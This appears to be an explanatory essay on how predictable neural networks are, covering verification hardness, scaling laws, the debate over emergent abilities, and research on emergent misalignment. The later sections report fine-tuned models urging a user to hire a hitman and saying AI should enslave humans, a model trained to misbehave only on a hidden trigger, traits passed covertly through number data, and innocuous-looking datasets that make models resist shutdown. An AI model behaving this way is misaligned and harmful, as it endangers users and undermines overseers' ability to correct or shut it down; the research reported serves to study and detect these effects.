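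A result on how hard it is to check a network is more relevant to a single pass. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, for instance an unsafe one, is *NP-complete*. It is quick to confirm that a particular input leads to an unsafe output, but finding such an input, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to confirm. Every known method for NP-complete problems takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size in the worst cases.

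The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be inputs that are either 0 (false) or 1 (true). The condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" then becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

which equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute many conditions like this and add up the results. Its output reaches the number of conditions only if some input satisfies all of them at once, and deciding whether such an input exists is a famous NP-complete problem. Further units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.

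The number of possible cases also shows the difficulty. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear and easy to check, but a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Yet in the same paper, Katz and colleagues presented a program that verified properties of 300-unit networks, which were prototypes for a drone collision-avoidance system. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once because most of them could not occur.

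Worst-case hardness means that for any method, some networks will defeat it, if the usual conjecture about NP-complete problems is true. These may be networks built to encode a logic puzzle, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they include trained networks. The practical outlook for large language models is poor anyway, partly because they are much bigger and partly because nobody can specify "a harmful reply" as a range of output values.

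Verification also has to cover every possible input, which most forecasts don't. In Bedau's example from the Game of Life, one can't in general tell whether a particular random arrangement will quickly produce a glider without running it. But one can run many random arrangements, count how many do, and state a reliable law about how often it happens.

The same method works for networks, and NP-completeness does not affect how much testing it requires. Suppose the support agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a wrongful refusal. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would do this only about 5 per cent of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$), so its owner can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. She doesn't need to know the weights, and the calculation is the same for a network of any size.

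She has an average for requests like the ones in her sample, and it is compatible with several hundred wrongful refusals in a million. It doesn't hold for a customer who searches for wording that makes the agent fail. That customer is looking for the worst case and, unlike someone who wants to prove that the agent is safe, can stop as soon as he finds one example.

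## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

The owner of the support agent can only test a model that already exists. If her supplier is training a larger one, any forecast about it has to come from smaller models. Such forecasts can work well for one quantity, the *loss*, which is the penalty that training reduces. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Researchers often convert it to *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

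A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or computing power. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of weights, $d$ is the amount of training data, and $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. Researchers estimate all the constants by training a range of models. Suppose both exponents, $\iota$ and $\kappa$, are 0.3. Using ten times as many weights then halves the second term, because $10^{-0.3}$ is about 0.5, and using ten times as much data halves the third. The computing power needed is proportional to $p$ times $d$, so halving both terms takes about 100 times as much computing power.

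Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. But when Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million, the result depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations they could not see a law. With 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly, and with 256 they found an accurate one. They needed many combinations because small models are very sensitive to these settings, and the law describes only well-tuned models.

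### The claim of 2022

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add, translate or process a refund, and scores on such tasks do not always improve smoothly as the loss falls. Three-digit addition became a standard example. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent, according to figures from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

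In the same year, Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, which they thought nobody could have predicted from smaller models. *Emergence* (2025) describes their charts of eight abilities in five families of models, where performance rises sharply once training uses about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives taking college-level exams and working out a word's intended meaning as further examples.

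These models are long obsolete, but the claim about prediction still matters. If useful abilities can appear without warning, so can dangerous ones, and a developer who finds no trace of an ability in a series of small models would learn little about whether the next large one will have it.

### The mirage objection

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the answers. The usual score for arithmetic, called exact match, gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Stanford HAI points out that a sum with one wrong digit therefore counts as just as bad as one that is wildly wrong. If an answer has $n$ tokens and each is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is $q^n$. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

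| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Models can seem to go from failure to success at a task within a narrow range of sizes, even when their accuracy in predicting each token improves steadily with size.

The same arithmetic removes the apparent acceleration in the addition example. If each answer has three digits, each digit is one token, and errors are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits being right. Exact match rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, which looks like a sudden acceleration. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so its growth slows slightly.

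Small tests make gradual improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets half of its tokens right will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 200 questions, it has an 82 per cent chance of scoring zero, so researchers may conclude that it has no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that small models in the GPT-3 family did better than chance at arithmetic. They also rescored the answers giving partial credit, and reported that the jumps became smooth curves. They then applied all-or-nothing scoring to image-recognition networks, for which nobody had claimed emergent abilities, and produced similar jumps. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

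Exact match is still often the right thing to measure. If a refund takes ten steps and one wrong step sends the money to the wrong account, the support agent's owner doesn't want partial credit. She could forecast the accuracy of each step and raise it to the tenth power, but this magnifies any error in her forecast. If she expects an accuracy of 0.95 per step and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, the share of correct refunds could be from 48 to 74 per cent. Her calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true.

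Berti and colleagues doubt that the objection explains as much as Schaeffer and colleagues claim. They note that partial credit treats 2724 as one token away from the correct answer, 9724, although it is wrong by 7,000. But getting three digits out of four right may be real progress towards learning addition, even if the answer is unusable. Their complaint about how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities is stronger. An ability qualified only if the difference between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median change from one model to the next. For four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, that ratio is only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

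### Jumps that survive smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on a task usually improves smoothly while accuracy jumps. But they also found exceptions, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores jumped even on metrics that give partial credit.

In later experiments described by Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on multiple-choice exams. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct choice, rather than counting correct answers, and still found jumps. The jumps came when a model's loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of its size. Forecasters may therefore do better to plot abilities against loss than against the number of weights.

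Gu and colleagues found sharp thresholds in how models learn facts. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and varied the proportion. A model learnt almost none of the biographies until the proportion passed a critical value, even after it had seen each fact thousands of times. The change also showed up in the loss. They argue that a network has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces the loss most. Learning a rare fact reduces the loss less than improving slightly on ordinary web text, until the fact becomes common enough or the network large enough. If the loss on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$ with model size $M$, their theory predicts that the threshold frequency for learning a fact falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A sudden change can therefore be predictable, given the right theory of its cause.

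Some jumps in performance look sudden only because an average score hides earlier changes. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found that scores on easy and hard questions often moved in opposite directions. These invented scores for models of four increasing sizes show how this works.

| Size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
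|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Third | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Largest | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Anyone who saw only the average would think nothing had happened until the largest model. Wu and Lo propose fitting the two groups of questions separately and combining the forecasts. Their method uses information researchers already have, but Berti and colleagues note that the work mainly covers multiple-choice tests and relies on past results to sort the questions.

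### Training the same model many times

Most published scaling curves use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how much these curves change with the random seed, the number that fixes choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size.

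At many sizes, models with the same architecture and the same kind of training data fell into two clusters, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did badly. As the models grew, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain size, but the average result and the share of models in the successful cluster mostly rose gradually.

Suppose successful training runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises from 40 per cent at one model size to 60 per cent at the next. The average score then rises from 39 to 56 per cent, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing an apparent breakthrough, a 16 per cent chance of seeing the ability vanish in the larger model, and a 48 per cent chance of seeing no change. Zhao and colleagues found real examples of this in a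 counting task, where one seed produced a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the starting weights a seed gives a small model have no meaningful relation to those it gives a larger one.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the highest loss on any single token in the answer, a measure that changes continuously as the model improves, so harsh scoring did not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore wrong if they meant that a continuous measure always shows steady improvement. The usual view that an ability appears at a fixed size was also wrong. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run at each size could easily mistake the size at which success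 becomes likely for the size at which it becomes possible.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and questions from the MMLU exam collection. The paper describes 80 restarts for each mixture, although its appendix gives 20 for some of the results on the larger model.

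When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the training data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, one group of smaller models still scored close to zero, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all the smaller models scored around that level or better, as the larger model already did reliably at 10 per cent. Loss on the exam questions also formed clusters, including some that accuracy had hidden.

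This brings the result closer to real language models, but the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learnt to reply with one of the permitted letters. Reinitialising the last layers of a trained model may also produce a different kind of variation than training from scratch does. The addition experiment avoids both problems, but its models were tiny.

A third experiment shows that two runs can learn different rules from the same examples. The researchers trained small models to turn sentences into questions. A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", so tests that used only such sentences could not have shown which rule a model had learnt. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", however, moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't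 my unicorn who sing does move?" Most six-layer models trained on one mixture of sentences learnt the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on cases like this, while some learnt the first-auxiliary rule and scored zero.

### What changes inside the network

To explain why a run succeeds or fails, we need to know what the successful networks have learnt. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied this question in the open Pythia models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size and copies of the weights saved throughout training.

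One of their tasks was to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, for example, the next number should be 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learnt this by the end of training, but some smaller ones never did. Among those that learnt it, the step at which the ability appeared varied from seed to seed, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low until that step, then rose abruptly. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring cannot explain the jump. But the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a rise over several hundred steps would also look abrupt.

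The jump coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier positions in a text when processing each position. A network has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of which positions draw on which. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another attended to the earlier copy of the sequence. The model needed both patterns to continue the sequence correctly.

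To check that these patterns caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues computed them in the copy saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, changing nothing else. With the patterns of up to 16 heads inserted, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance. It evidently already had most of what it needed to use the information, but did not yet attend to the right places.

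The difficulty of finding the right pattern may explain the sudden learning. In an artificial task, each output depended on certain positions in a row of 0s and 1s, and the model had to learn which ones. With 16 positions, sets of about half the positions were the hardest to learn, plausibly because there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16, but only 16 ways to choose one and one way to choose all 16. With 32 positions, there are about 600 million ways to choose half, and the models almost never learnt such tasks within 10,000 training steps.

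In another task, the models had to predict cellular automata. Each cell depended only on the three nearest cells in the row above, but this pattern became much harder to find as the rows grew longer. With 512 cells in a row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct cells, the models began learning almost immediately, so the search for the pattern had held them up.

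Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns separately. If so, larger models would succeed more often simply because they have more heads. If each head had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a pattern, the chance that at least one would find it would be 34 per cent with 8 heads and 81 per cent with 32. Each run would still either find the pattern or miss it, which fits the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues observed.

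The Pythia results come from simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights, and more complicated abilities may depend on other changes. Inserting the patterns also did not predict the jump, because the researchers had to take them from a later copy that already had the ability.

Michaud and colleagues have proposed an explanation for how the loss could fall smoothly even if networks learn in jumps. They suggest that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time. Each skill has little effect on the average loss, so the total falls smoothly, just as a city's electricity use can change gradually although each household switches its lamps fully on or off.

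### Progress before the jump

Sometimes a network is changing steadily while its test scores stay flat. Power and colleagues reported an example in 2022, which they called *grokking*. Small networks trained on arithmetic learnt their training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Much later in the same training run, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. Unlike the jumps in the Pythia models, this improvement came after the training loss had settled.

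In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network. It had learnt addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network represented numbers as angles around a circle and combined them using trigonometry. To add $a$ and $b$, it gave each possible answer $c$ a score that was roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ runs over a few frequencies that the network had learnt to use. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

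Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the saved copies of the network and measure how far the method had developed. They checked how well the network performed with only the important frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples without them. By both measures, the trigonometric method developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. That accuracy jumped later, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

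These *progress measures* show that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the network. But Nanda and colleagues could define them only because they had already worked out how the finished network did its task. Someone watching the first such network train would not have known which frequencies to keep, or that frequencies mattered. To forecast a large language model's abilities with such measures, a forecaster would have to know the mechanism behind an ability before any model had it.

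Forecasters can sometimes get early warning of an ability without any theory of its mechanism. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues, who trained small models further on a task the models would otherwise fail. Some then acquired the ability at a smaller size than usual. Forecasters still have to name the ability in advance and have examples of it.

Berti and colleagues describe another possible warning sign. Elhady and colleagues took Llama 2 7B, an English-centred model, and trained one copy further on Basque text alone and another on Basque mixed with 20 per cent English. The mixed copy's accuracy on tests in Basque jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other copy's never made a similar jump. The researchers then tested the copies on puzzles that contained no ordinary language, such as working out from a few examples that the answer is the largest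 number in a list. Within the first 2,000 steps, the copy trained only on Basque had lost nearly all of its ability to solve them, well before the gap between the copies appeared in the Basque tests.

So researchers can find useful signs of progress without knowing the full mechanism. But Elhady and colleagues built their puzzles to diagnose a failure they had already seen. A better test would be to choose the measure first and then use it to forecast the next jump in ability. Baherwani and colleagues mention a recent method that searches smooth loss curves for hidden breakthroughs without anyone specifying which ability to look for. However, detecting a breakthrough as it happens is easier than predicting one.

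### Forecasting test scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to forecast or showed no trend. Sudden jumps are therefore only one of several ways a forecast can fail.

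The figure of 39 per cent depends on the models and methods in that study. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared their results on ten of the tasks with another research group's. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training data seemed better. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better techniques may solve some of these problems.

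A much larger survey by Sun and Wang, summarised by Berti and colleagues, covered 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Average scores changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves but with no sharp transitions, and beyond a certain size the gains became hard to predict. This is good evidence against the idea that every model gains an ability at the same size, but weak evidence against jumps in individual models, because averaging over thousands of models with different data and training would smooth them out. If one family learns a skill at 3 billion weights, another at 7 billion and another at 20 billion, the average rises gradually.

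Researchers can get steadier forecasts by predicting the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only about 2 per cent of models exceed at each level of pre-training computing power. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to earlier models remained accurate for models released in the following months, with about the expected share exceeding it. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, presumably because developers had found better ways to train them. But the main check of the forecasts used later models within the same range of computing power as the earlier ones, so it did not show whether the curve extends to larger models.

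A flexible forecaster can do better than a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on records of other models' training. Given the first 20 per cent of a new run, it forecast scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula that was given the model's true future loss. The network's ranges, meant to contain 80 per cent of the results, contained 77.6 per cent. This shows that the fixed formulas had been missing information in the records, including how the loss varied from token to token. But the network needs the first fifth of a run, so it cannot predict a larger model's scores before training starts. An average error of two points could also hide a few large misses, such as a rare jump.

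A more hopeful result is that models trained on the same data seem to have the same abilities when they have the same perplexity, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported this in 2025. Lourie, Cho and colleagues named it the *perplexity-capability correspondence* in 2026 and assumed it in their own work without testing it again. If it holds, researchers comparing two designs on the same data can concentrate on the loss, which they can predict fairly well. They would still need to find out which abilities a model would have at a perplexity that no model has reached yet.

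The two Llama models trained on Basque reached almost the same perplexity in that language, but their test scores differed by up to seven points. They had different training data, so this does not contradict the correspondence between loss and performance, but it shows how easily the correspondence can fail when training data differ. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Among models trained on the same mixture, training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while performance on the exam questions split into separate groups. The failed runs might have had slightly higher losses, and these were small models with partly random weights. Even so, the result suggests that models with the same or nearly the same average loss can differ greatly in one ability.

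### Where the surprise comes from

In the addition example, the prediction depends heavily on which curve the forecaster chooses. Suppose the forecaster knew only that the models with 6 and 13 billion weights scored 1 and 8 per cent, and wanted to predict the score at 175 billion. A straight line against the logarithm of size gives about 32 per cent, and a standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent gives about 99. Both pass exactly through the two known points, but the true score was 80. Results from more models would have helped to choose between the curves, so part of the surprise came from having too little data and no good reason to prefer one curve.

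The metric explains why the score seemed to accelerate, at least if the digits were roughly independent. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a harsh metric can make steady progress look sudden. Switching to accuracy per digit removes the acceleration, but a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the first two per-digit figures would put the largest model's accuracy at 115 per cent, which is impossible.

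Each of these three scores is a single figure for one model, so nobody can tell from them how much was due to the seed. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that luck matters most near the size at which an ability becomes possible, and less as models grow well beyond it. For a developer training the largest model yet, luck may therefore have little effect on three-digit addition but still affect whether some newer ability appears. Repeated training runs would let the developer estimate the probability of that ability appearing, but they would cost too much at that size.

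The Pythia models give the best evidence that some of the surprise comes from the mechanism behind an ability. Their probability of giving the correct token stayed low until they learnt certain attention patterns, so giving partial credit or fitting a better curve to the earlier scores would not have revealed when the jump would come. Training with more random seeds would have given a range of likely times. To narrow that range for a particular run, a forecaster would need some sign that the patterns were forming, but for most abilities of large models nobody yet knows which patterns to look for.

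## Can small changes in training alter behaviour in ways nobody foresaw?

A model can also change a great deal without getting larger. Companies often fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand examples of their own. The owner of the support agent might use her staff's old emails to make the agent's replies sound more like theirs. She would then check the tone and perhaps the refund decisions, but she would not think to check whether the agent had started recommending crimes.

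In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that very narrow fine-tuning could alter a model's behaviour in unforeseen ways, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller, peer-reviewed account.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer in the training set was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests, as expected. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly and what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. In another answer, it wrote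 that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to these questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

These percentages come from an automatic judge, another copy of GPT-4o, which scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers left out answers that a similar judge rated incoherent.

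Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. One learnt from secure code, and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learnt from the same insecure code, but this time the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. None of the three showed similar misalignment. Since the third used identical code, the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that models pick up the intent behind the examples, because someone who adds flaws to code without saying so probably means harm. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees offered a simpler explanation that also fits the control results: a stated purpose may just tie the behaviour to requests that state such a purpose.

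The effect was nearly absent in weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, but reached about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. Other training data produced it too. James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two models on subtly harmful advice about a single subject, and the reply to the referees quotes their rates of misaligned answers:

| Subject of the bad advice | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48% | 18% |
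| Law | 40% | 5% |
| Security | 51% | 14% |

Whether a test reveals misalignment also depends on how it is worded. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment rose in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained a model to give misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

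### Traits that pass through numbers

In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those sequences with the instruction removed. Misalignment appeared again, mostly when the test questions resembled the training format. But numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often in the training set, so someone reading the data carefully might have become suspicious.

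Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass through numbers that have no such associations, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a design in which researchers prompt a "teacher" model by telling it, for example, that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982", and the researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the sequences alone. When they later ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes talks enthusiastically about cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small Qwen model. The teacher and the student have to start from the same weights.

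A simplified case shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has weights $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that makes the student copy the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

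$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never takes the student away from the teacher's weights, even if the inputs are only numbers. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the teacher is no longer a small change away and the argument fails. If the teacher is merely following a prompt, the argument must also assume that the prompt acts like a small change in weights. The argument also doesn't show that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice.

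Adding ordinary data to a training set can bring out a behaviour that the original data did not produce. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many lists of that kind produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time.

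Clarke and colleagues have a simple explanation for the strange result that adding harmless data brings out the trait. In the first training set, every example contains both the task (continuing numbers) and the name Michael, so either could predict German. Suppose the task's signal is three times as strong as the name's. The model needs weights $a$ for the task and $b$ for the name such that $3a + b = 1$, and training favours small weights. The smallest are $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so the task accounts for 90 per cent of the trait and the name for only 10 per cent. An ordinary conversation has no numbers to continue, so the trait barely shows. The harmless lists contain the task without the trait, which forces $a$ towards zero and $b$ towards one.

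### Old names for birds

In the third case, Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in 2025 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered questions on other subjects in a nineteenth-century manner. The researchers called this kind of result *weird generalization* and reported that the effect was much weaker in models with published weights.

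Clarke and colleagues found that the effect could be strong there too when the training data included certain other examples. With only 600 examples of old names, all addressed to Michael, at most 10 per cent of replies to Michael on general questions sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use, the share rose to 72 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 77 per cent for Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. Replies to users with other names hardly changed.

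### What a reader of the data could have noticed

Someone checking the training data in the German experiment would have found lists of whole numbers, with nothing false or offensive in them. A keyword filter could not have caught German in the data because it contained no words. A knowledgeable reader of the bird data might have noticed that the names were old, but would still have had to guess that a model would become old-fashioned in its views on everything else. The examples were equally consistent with a model learning only to use old names for birds.

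Checking each file separately also misses effects that appear only when files are combined. The 5,000 lists for Michael had no effect by themselves, and the other 100,000 were harmless. A company that trained a test model on each file would have approved both, and then produced the German-speaking model by combining them.

Betley and colleagues report that their first results surprised even researchers in the field. They add, in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that as far as they know no one had predicted such behaviour. But people are poor judges of what they would have predicted, and neither statement includes forecasts that could be scored.

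Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, did collect forecasts, but for other datasets. They used an automated search to find small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in at least one of eight ways, such as making it resist being shut down or act distressed. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of these sets and chose which of the eight behaviours they expected each set to cause. The results cover 168 predictions from 21 researchers, excluding four people who failed an attention check. Many sets caused several behaviours, and naming any one of them counted as correct, so random guesses would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, and a recent OpenAI model was right 86 per cent of the time.

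Both figures need careful interpretation, because about 67 per cent of the datasets made the model resist shutdown. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have beaten the researchers, and the OpenAI model gave it often. When an answer counted as correct only if it named the behaviour the search had aimed for, random guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent, while the researchers scored 21 per cent and the OpenAI model 57 per cent. By either measure the researchers did little better than guessing, but the OpenAI model's score shows that the data contained clues they had missed.

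### Explanations inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation before and after training on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten with the strongest control over misalignment.

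The strongest of the ten features responds, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. As with any feature, the names could be wrong, but that would not alter the effect on the models' answers.

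This suggests that further training can strengthen a character the model learned in pre-training, when it learned to continue text by all sorts of characters, including villains. When developers train the model on bad car advice, strengthening a villain makes every training example more probable, but it can also affect the model's answers about money and marriage. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by adding one of them. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

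*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that separately trained misaligned models end up with nearly the same direction in their activations. If that direction exists before fine-tuning, a small shift along it should be easy to learn.

Training doesn't find the narrower solution, which is to give bad advice about cars and otherwise behave as before. That solution requires the network to strengthen the villain only when cars come up, and nothing in the data rewards this restraint, because every example is about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work from 2026 that describes broad misalignment as an easily reached solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule.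 They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers in one subject, misalignment spread to other subjects, even though the only training signal was a single score for each answer. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

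*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects explanations based on personas because they treat the model too much like a person. It argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary, data-dependent generalisation whose direction can be predicted from the original model's representations. Both sides agree that the cause predates the fine-tuning, but they disagree about whether "character" is a good word for it.

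### Whether the explanations predict new cases

Most of this work started from models that were already misaligned. OpenAI's team found the toxic persona feature by comparing such models with the original model, and note that they knew what misbehaviour to look for.

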